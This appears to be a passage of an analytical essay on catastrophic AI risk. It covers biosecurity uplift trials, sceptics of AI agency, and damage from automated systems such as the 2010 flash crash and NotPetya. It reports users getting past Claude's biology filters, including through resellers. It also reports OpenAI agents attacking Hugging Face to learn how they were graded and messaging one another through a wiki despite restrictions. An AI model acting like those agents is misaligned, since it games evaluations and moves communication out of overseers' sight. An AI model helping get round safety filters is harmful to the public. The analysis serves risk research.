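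| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: handling small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extension: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759).

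AI looks more useful on the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped a little, though it may have made no difference or hindered people slightly. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

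The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one, and a moderate effect could matter in a long process. If AI made someone 20% more likely to succeed at each of ten independent steps, they would be about six times as likely to complete the whole process.

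Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Many may have used it badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. But people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

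### Bad advice and the DNA task

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work requires skills that text can't teach. The original data on assembling DNA seemed to support this. Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, 56 apparently requested the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that used the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. Many participants had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

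Someone can choose the pieces entirely on a computer, where a language model should be most useful, but the models of 2025 often gave wrong advice. Their mistakes therefore explain part of the poor result, and clumsiness explains less of it than it seemed to. The 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose badly might also have failed at the work by hand. If all 60 had chosen well and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have been 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group. Most of them would probably still have failed to produce the virus.

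Newer models might do better. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but still fell short on parts of the test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do by itself, but the laboratory is simulated.

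No published trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models in a real laboratory, or experienced biologists using any model in one. The trial by Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one process. Writing for METR, one of the trial's researchers calls for similar trials about every six months and notes that four new leading models came out while this one was running. The researcher expects studies of expert teams working on new designs to be much harder, because such people are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading written biology test.

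### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down or teach, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready. Danzig's remark about the hands-on feel that biological work requires is typical of the argument that tacit knowledge protects the world from amateurs. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people who rely on this protection treat several very different skills as one.

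Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last skill, which requires expert judgement, is a real barrier, but they think the simplest ways of misusing biology require only basic skills, which are common. US universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

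Both sides can find support in Hong and colleagues' trial. More than half of the participants who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which many had expected to be hard without a teacher. But no more than 18% of either group produced the virus, even though the task was simplified and the equipment was already in place. Biology students' success doesn't show that somebody working in secret could do the same, because most students have teachers and colleagues to correct them.

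The main disagreement is whether an attacker could succeed with basic skills alone, and nobody can safely test this in the open. Even if expert judgement is necessary, it may be a weaker barrier than it looks, because judgement partly consists of answering questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at answering troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AI might therefore supply knowledge that takes people years to acquire, so that attackers would need to learn only the manual skills that Jia and colleagues consider easy. In the 2025 trial, AI mostly failed to fill this gap, partly because novices couldn't tell when its advice was wrong.

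### Whether help to experts matters more

An expert is more likely than a novice to notice wrong advice and to know what to ask next, so some people who study biological risk think that trials with novices measure the wrong thing. Anything that makes a beginner capable will probably have helped trained biologists first, so a policy that takes effect only once novices succeed may come too late. The past attackers who came closest to succeeding, including Ivins and some of Aum's members, also had scientific training.

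The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a mass killing if they could. A population of 300 million would include 300 such people, while the expected number among 200,000 biologists with doctorates would be 0.2, so there would probably be none. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, each expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each novice. That is quite possible while novices have almost no chance of succeeding, but not if their chance were 1 in 100, because an expert's chance would then have to exceed 100%.

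The comparison leaves out people in between, such as the many thousands who finish a biology degree each year and never do research. They know enough to catch some of an AI's mistakes, and they far outnumber experts. AI may help them most, but the trials provide little evidence about them.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases in which working scientists used AI for research that could be dangerous. All five involved state-supported or institutional research. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. The same research could lead to vaccines and medicines or to weapons, and Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which they wanted.

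| Research | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Filters blocked the first requests, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Older, weaker models helped with planning and data analysis over several weeks |
| How a family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity | Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
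| Animal venoms, mainly for new painkillers | Helped build a collection of venom molecules and a program to improve them |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Helped with several projects and with progress reports that kept the substances vague |

The amount of help varied a lot. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got limited benefit, because its filters had restricted the work to models that couldn't do expert-level research. The filters let the last three projects through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to assess what an expert might do with new research. Anthropic concludes that filters alone can't separate good uses from bad in this area, and wants to offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

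These cases show that experts see enough value in AI to get around restrictions on it, as some of these users did by going through resellers. They don't measure uplift, since nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without Claude, and Anthropic itself says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude. Anthropic's tests in 2025 clearly showed that its models at the time couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous research, but the company says the evidence for its current models is uncertain.

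Such harm wouldn't require bad intentions either. A well-meaning scientist who uses AI to study a more dangerous virus could release it by accident, and the outbreak would spread just as one started by an attacker would.

### From a laboratory task to ten million deaths

Hong and colleagues' trial is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 AI was not skilled enough to enable a novice to cause even a disaster, the lowest level of severity. Even with a working laboratory, all the materials and no safety filters, 95% of the AI group failed to complete a simplified version of one part of the process. The trial doesn't show that the same is true for experts or late-2026 models.

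The trial also suggests that skill isn't the only obstacle. About one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. If those tasks were the main obstacle to attacks, many people could already carry one out. Something else must be preventing attacks, such as the harder steps that the trial left out, the difficulty of getting materials or, as the low number of attempts so far suggests, a lack of motive.

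Reaching ten million deaths is harder still, and no trial has tested it. An attacker might make a dangerous virus that spreads poorly, or one that governments contain with quarantines and vaccines. How far an outbreak spreads depends on the disease and the world's defences, and being able to follow a laboratory procedure gives an attacker little control over either. An ordinary pandemic also wouldn't cause extinction. Biology is therefore a plausible but so far unproven way for narrow skill to cause a catastrophe without a general agent.

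Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people how much the trial should change estimates of the risk. The respondents were biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%.

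The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Such an outbreak would be a disaster but not necessarily a catastrophe. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they learned the results and 0.2% afterwards. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the median was 0.7%. The forecasters took laboratory skill seriously as a sign of danger but expected the risk to grow much less than the skill.

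## How skeptics of AI agency judge narrow capability

People who expect AI to become a skilled laboratory adviser usually expect it to become a capable agent too. Several prominent researchers don't think the methods behind today's language models lead to general agents. If they are right, most of the worries behind the agency view are misplaced, at least for now. But these sceptics disagree widely about whether narrow skill would still be dangerous.

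### Mediocre AI with too much access

Gary Marcus has long regarded language models as an "off-ramp" on the road to general AI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he nevertheless warned about "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. Such a system could do great harm if enough people used it or if it had enough access to the outside world, much as a fool with the nuclear codes could. Marcus thought that, at worst, terrorists might use language models to cause a nuclear war or spread a disease worse than covid-19.

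Marcus still held roughly this view in September 2026, when he wrote in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026) that "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". He thinks humans are too widespread and genetically diverse for AI to kill everyone, but he sees a real risk of catastrophe from AI-generated pathogens, wars started by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he added that machines are not trying to take over the world and are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes they eventually will be. In October he told Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that the White House was leaving infrastructure vulnerable by letting companies police themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

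Marcus agrees with the narrow-skill camp that catastrophe doesn't require a general agent, but he objects that current systems are too unreliable for the power people are giving them, not that they are too clever. He points out that no search engine or route planner has ever unexpectedly hacked a website.

Unreliability makes some dangers worse and others smaller. A hospital that relies on an erratic system may harm its patients. A criminal can often tolerate errors, since a phishing program that fails on 99 people in 100 still finds a hundred victims among 10,000. Errors are a bigger obstacle for someone working on a virus, and bad advice was one reason AI helped novices so little in the 2025 laboratory trial. Marcus's reasons therefore support his fear of accidents and hacking better than his fear of AI-generated pathogens.

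A short story by another skeptic takes the idea of mediocre AI to an extreme. Companies replace experts with chatbots that are worse at the work, and the few experts who remain can't correct all the mistakes. The government then connects an AI warning system to its nuclear weapons because the system did well in more than a million hours of simulations. The system mistakes a group of balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

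The story's author considers this scenario very unlikely, but neither camp's view covers it. The system has no superhuman skill and no goals of its own. It could cause a catastrophe because it has access and people trust it too much, as some US officers trusted Maven.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat misuse of AI as a serious but ordinary security problem. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They expect the same of AI partly because of a "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what a system can do and what it can do reliably. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through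 a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than twenty years because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, because an attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) says this explicitly, and argues that the best place to stop harm from misuse is downstream of the model, at the point where an attack would reach its victims.

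A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password could ask one model to summarise the employee's public posts and another to write a friendly email about a conference. Each request is innocent by itself, and neither model is given the plan that connects them. A developer that blocked all such requests would also block ordinary marketing. Email filters, browsers that warn about fake websites, and staff with some training can all stop the attack whether or not AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate defences against biological weapons on the stages where an attacker has to obtain materials.

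Because defenders can use AI too, Narayanan and Kapoor think researchers should measure the balance between offence and defence in each field, not just what a model could do for an attacker.

Ellis (2026), who works in computer security, takes a similar view in *Dichotomies*. He thinks AI makes security work faster and more urgent but doesn't change its fundamentals.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions on a huge scale, a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 at about 2%, but the asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to discover dangerous AI systems early, because no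 company would give a more important job to a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly.

But a speculative risk isn't necessarily small. Astronomers took a 2% chance seriously enough to keep measuring. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also disputes that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without making sure they have the right aims.

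### What a model adds to existing tools

Marginal risk is the harm a new model adds beyond what would have happened with existing tools. Suppose criminals with today's tools would break into 100 hospitals next year. If only criminals used a new model, the number might rise to 150, a marginal risk of 50 break-ins. If hospitals also used the model to repair their software, the number might fall to 80, a marginal risk of minus 20, even though the criminals have the same model in both cases.

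Kapoor and Narayanan apply this reasoning to software flaws. Security researchers have long had automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. The tools didn't ruin computer security, because defenders had them too and had better access to their own systems. Language models add something, but they should be compared with these tools, not with a person working by hand.

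The two researchers admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The researchers expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk too, and want governments to pay for stronger defences. They prefer this to restricting models, since openly available models are only months behind the best ones. They concede that the US government is not very good at the patient, coordinated work that such defences need.

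In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argued against the alarm about Claude Mythos by considering how much it improved on earlier models. Anthropic had at first kept Mythos private because of its hacking skill, but Newport pointed out that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 serious flaws. On one security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

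That comparison looks less reassuring when we count failures instead of successes, because the share of tasks the model failed roughly halved. Marginal risk also depends on which model is the baseline. If each of ten new models were only 10% more dangerous than the one before, no comparison between consecutive models would cause alarm, but the tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether to release one model, but less useful for estimating total danger, which is what matters for catastrophe.

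### Sceptics who doubt both dangers

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, but he has little sympathy for their warnings. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said he had "zero concerns" about the year's incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. He blamed them on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

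Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, gives a similar explanation. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and blamed the Hugging Face incident mainly on "bad engineering practices". He said chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

Both are probably right that better containment would have prevented the attack, but preventable accidents still happen when companies are careless or in a hurry. LeCun's remark about the agents is true of their assigned task but not of their methods, since nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

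LeCun has said less about misuse. In Seoul in October, he said developers can fine-tune language models to refuse to give dangerous answers, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the South Korean outlet iNews24. He also said current AI only reproduces knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share many of his doubts about superintelligence, call such refusals "extremely brittle". Fine-tuning also does little to stop someone who has downloaded a model and can train the refusals away.

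In April, LeCun dismissed the concern about Mythos as "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. He was replying to a security company's claim that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis as Mythos. If the claim is true, Mythos adds less risk than Anthropic suggested. But the total risk of misuse would be higher than if only Mythos had the skill, because many more people could afford it and a developer couldn't contain it by restricting access to one model.

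Other sceptics doubt that AI could take over the world, because good systems tend to be specialised. Training corrects the flaws that make a system worse at its job but can leave other flaws in place. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories without playing worse chess. Similarly, an AI that excels at office work might have flaws that would make it bad at conquest. To take over, it would need to be among the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking and engineering, while competing with people and other AIs that specialise in each.

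One objection to the sceptics is that companies want AI that can plan, persuade and run large organisations, so training will correct many of the relevant flaws. General models also tend to improve at most things together, whereas a person usually improves at a few. These are good objections, but the sceptics can still reply that an AI trying to take over has to be stronger than its rivals, and improving from year to year doesn't guarantee that.

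Even if the specialisation argument works, it applies only to world domination. In one version, a flawed AI kills ten million people before anyone stops it, and governments then regulate AI much more strictly. That may be reassuring about extinction, but it is a catastrophe by the definition used here. The argument also partly supports the narrow-skill view, because if specialised systems remain the best at each task, the most capable hacking system or virus-design tool could well be narrow.

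### Which doubts lower which risk

Misuse and loss of control both require an AI with a dangerous skill, but misuse also requires a person who directs it, while loss of control requires the AI to pursue a goal. Someone who doubts that AI will become a general agent therefore has a reason to worry less about loss of control. They have only a little reason to worry less about misuse, because agents let criminals do more, as the Chinese espionage campaign showed. Someone who doubts that AI will have the dangerous skill can worry less about both.

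| Reason for doubt | Does it lower the risk of losing control? | Does it lower the risk of misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models won't become general agents | Yes | Only a little |
| AI is too unreliable for important work | It makes a successful takeover less likely but accidents more likely | Yes where mistakes are costly to the attacker, much less where retrying is cheap |
| AI only reproduces existing knowledge | Yes | It lowers the risk from new weapons, but not from known ones |
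| Companies can build better sandboxes | Yes, if they do it | No, because criminals get their access as users |
| Existing tools can already do much of this | No | It lowers the added risk, not the total |
| Defenders can use AI too | Somewhat | Yes, if they act in time |
| Humans are too resilient to die out | It lowers the risk of extinction, not of catastrophe | The same |

Marcus is mostly consistent. He doubts that AI will soon take over, but he worries about people misusing it and about accidents, and his reasons for the doubt don't undermine the worry. He is less consistent when he calls AI mediocre but warns of AI-generated pathogens, because creating them would take more skill and reliability than he usually credits AI with.

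Narayanan and Kapoor are consistent too, because they use separate arguments for the two risks. Their conclusion about misuse relies on defences being ready, which depends more on governments and companies than on AI. That conclusion is least reassuring in biology, where an attacker might need to succeed only once. A critic's reply, *AI is not normal technology*, also identifies biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

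The two parts of LeCun's position are harder to reconcile. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, he said there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, but granted that they were superhuman at translation and some coding, as reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. His first claim is about generality, but in the second he concedes a superhuman skill close to the one hackers need.

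A skeptic of AI agency could accept that AI has narrow superhuman skill and still expect no catastrophe, if AI is superhuman only in fields where misuse does limited harm and is weak in biology. Cyberattacks, for example, do a lot of damage, but no one has shown how they would kill ten million people. This position is coherent, but it would have to be checked again with every new model.

### What the progress of 2026 changes

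The leading agents, which are built on language models, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This is strong evidence against the view that such models would be useless as agents. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's view, because he had already made exceptions for mathematics and software and expects AI to improve gradually in many fields rather than suddenly become superhuman. But the list of exceptions is growing, as the recent results in physics and freelance work show.

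Marcus replies that useful systems can still be untrustworthy. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), published during a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October", he granted that friends had got a lot out of AI, mainly for coding, but thought it had arguably been a net loss for society so far. The progress makes his word "mediocre" look dated but doesn't weaken his point about access. People are more likely to give passwords and bank details to an agent that works well for a whole day than to one that fails within minutes, so the more reliable agent's rarer mistakes may do more harm.

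Kapoor and Narayanan have changed their minds the most openly. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they "underplayed the importance of jaggedness" and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They had also been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still testing a model. Hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Some also used an old wiki to message one another despite restrictions on doing so.

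These skeptics still see the incidents mainly as a security problem. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling more capable agents will take new research. They now call autonomous hacking an urgent risk because agents can carry out an entire hack themselves, and they want separate defences against other specific dangers, such as biological attacks and military AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected part of the defences and say it "must become central".

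The security expert Bruce Schneier is less inclined to see all of this as familiar. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) thinks the hacking that AIs do on their own, without malice, may be the most destabilising kind of AI hacking, and that the trend can continue without a major breakthrough. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics both expect cyber disruptions to become a regular part of life in the near future.

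Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents misbehaved in public while they were still far from being able to do serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done, so people had time to react. This is fair evidence about agents, as long as later ones don't become good at hiding their misbehavior before developers learn to control them.

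Smaller incidents may not give warning of catastrophic misuse. Small hacks tend to come before large ones, and companies can learn from each. But a person planning a biological attack would try to give no warning, and the first clear sign that AI had supplied the missing skill might be the outbreak. Failed attempts might provide a warning, though the Japanese police missed Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological attacks.

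## Harm from simple goals pursued at large scale

Some computer programs have caused hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in damage without any plan. They followed simple rules, such as selling in proportion to the market's trading volume or copying themselves to every computer within reach, and had no model of the people they affected. A single action usually does little harm, but a program can repeat it thousands of times a second, or on thousands of machines, before anyone steps in.

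A catastrophe caused this way would involve no general agent and no superhuman skill except speed. It would differ from the catastrophe Marcus fears from mediocre AI, because the program might do its job exactly as its makers intended.

### How small actions add up

Suppose a program runs on n computers and acts r times a second on each, each action does an average amount of harm h, and people need t seconds to stop it. Then

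total harm = n × r × t × h

A clerk who makes a one-dollar mistake every minute costs an employer $480 in an eight-hour day. A program that makes the same mistake 1,000 times a second on each of ten computers costs $36 million in an hour. The program is much faster than the clerk but no worse at the job, and it won't stop to check where the money is going.

The formula is too simple when actions trigger one another. If one program reacts to what another has just done, the harm can grow faster than either program's speed would suggest, as happened on the US stock market in 2010.

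### Two failures in automated trading

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts' value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report by US regulators the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (quoted in Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*).

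The rule treated a busy market as one with plenty of buyers. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If other programs passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400, even though nobody new wanted to buy. Something like this happened when high-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within seconds, traded over 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

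The contract's price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points for the day, and about $1 trillion of share value briefly disappeared. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000.

The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to rise, though the selling program kept running until about 2:51 p.m. By 3:08 the price was almost back to its level before the drop. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades, and the Dow closed down 348 points.

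Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their pattern of trading when prices fell in the 2010 flash crash. Their usual behaviour was harmless on an ordinary day, but these traders and other intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Human choices also contributed. The seller had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and with programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took 20 minutes. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market using orders he planned to cancel, so the crash may not have been entirely an accident.

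The losses at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, were harder to undo. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician forgot to copy new software to one of the firm's eight order-sending servers, which left an old program in place. The old program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It should have stopped when an order was complete, but the code that counted completed trades no longer worked with it.

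On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The firm lost over $460 million, an average of about $115 per trade. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the system after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

Knight had several chances to stop the faulty orders. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff didn't generally read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to an automatic stop, and Knight built up positions of more than $6 billion. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which set off the old program there too. They eventually stopped the orders, though the firm had no procedure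 for shutting the system down. People were watching throughout, but this helped little while they didn't know what was wrong.

### Malware that spread beyond its target

Malware that spreads by itself runs on other people's computers, so its makers may be unable to stop it, whereas Knight owned the computers on which it was losing money.

In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released a program called NotPetya to damage Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. It made data permanently unusable on the computers it reached, including computers at multinational companies with offices in Ukraine and at Russia's own state energy companies, Rosneft and Gazprom. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, *NotPetya*, 2021).

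Maersk, which handled nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, needed about two hours to disconnect its global network. Seventeen of its 76 ports stopped working. The company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. The recovery depended on luck because the program had destroyed every copy of some essential network data except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office.

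The damage also spread to companies whose computers the program never touched. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, estimate that customers of the firms hit lost $7.3 billion, four times what those firms lost themselves. They found no significant losses among the customers' own customers. Many of the affected companies borrowed from banks to get through the disruption. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Liberty Street Economics, 2021), by the same economists, points out that the attack had not hit the banks, and that the result might have been much worse if it had.

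NotPetya was a deliberate attack, so it is also a case of misuse. But much of the damage was a side effect, because the program kept spreading and could not distinguish a Ukrainian ministry from a Danish shipping company.

### Whether feeds change their users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks social media is a larger example. Companies often rank posts by how likely people are to click, reply or keep reading. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that a program can get more clicks if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the program would push users toward extremes. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

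*'Yeah, we're spooked'* (Davis, 2021) reports that Russell uses this example to argue that a machine can be a serious risk without outperforming people at everything. According to Computing's *Social media*, Russell said in the BBC's Reith Lectures that feeds were already more successful than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

One claim is that the program has learned to change people because doing so leads to more clicks later. A weaker claim is that ranking by engagement changes people, whether or not those changes lead to more clicks.

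The stronger claim requires a program that looks ahead. Suppose someone with varied interests clicks on 10 of every 100 posts, and would click on 15 after becoming more extreme. A program rewarded only for the next click isn't rewarded for causing that change, but one rewarded for clicks over a whole year might show a post the person is less likely to click today in order to cause it. That would take a little of the planning that the trading programs lacked, so Russell's strongest example involves some agency.

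*is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change users' preferences but doubts that current feeds do, because changing people is difficult and showing them more of what they already like probably brings in far more clicks. One reply mentions that Facebook has experimented with a method that can do some short-term planning to decide which notifications to send. CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, describes a study by a Berkeley team including Russell, in which some recommender systems tried to manipulate users' preferences and moods. The users were simulated, so the study shows what a feed could learn to do but not whether feeds have manipulated real people.

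Experiments have tested the weaker claim. The largest took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by engagement. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. After three months, users with the chronological feed had spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and knowledge had not detectably changed. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut people's exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

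These results count against dramatic claims, but they have limits. Meta made emergency changes to its ordinary feed around the election, so the comparison was with an altered version of the feed people normally saw. Three months may also be too short to undo years of influence. And if feeds change what politicians and newspapers say, everyone is affected, including the people who received the simpler feed.

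A later study of Twitter (now X), *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025), found that the platform's engagement-based ranking showed people more angry posts and more hostility toward political opponents than a chronological feed did. People didn't prefer the political posts the ranking selected. This is good evidence that clicks are a crude measure of what people want, but weaker evidence about whether the ranking changes users in lasting ways.

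Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of such posts in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 X users for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in the US population. But they changed the amount of hostile material directly, so the size of the change doesn't measure the effect of X's own ranking.

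*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in 2026, comes closer to that. Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's engagement-based feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the engagement-based feed moved toward more conservative opinions on some political issues, but people who switched away from it didn't move back. The feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. Turning off a feed may therefore not undo its effects, whereas the stock market recovered within minutes.

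Engagement ranking can evidently change some people's opinions a little. But none of these experiments shows that a feed has learned to make people more predictable, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. The evidence is far from supporting Russell's claim about the resurgence of fascism. Small effects could still matter in a close election, since 1% of 150 million votes is 1.5 million, but changing that many votes would not be a catastrophe in itself.

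### What a catastrophe would require

These cases show that large harm doesn't require agency, but they are much weaker evidence that catastrophe doesn't. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, less than a tenth of the hundreds of billions that was the threshold for a disaster in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The harm in the trading and malware cases was mainly financial, people noticed it within minutes or hours, and most of it was temporary. Knight never got its money back, but other traders gained part of what it lost.

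At least one of the following conditions would probably have to be different.

| Condition | In the trading and malware cases | In a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling | Most other systems kept working and helped with the recovery | Failures spread through power, water, food and banking faster than people can repair them |
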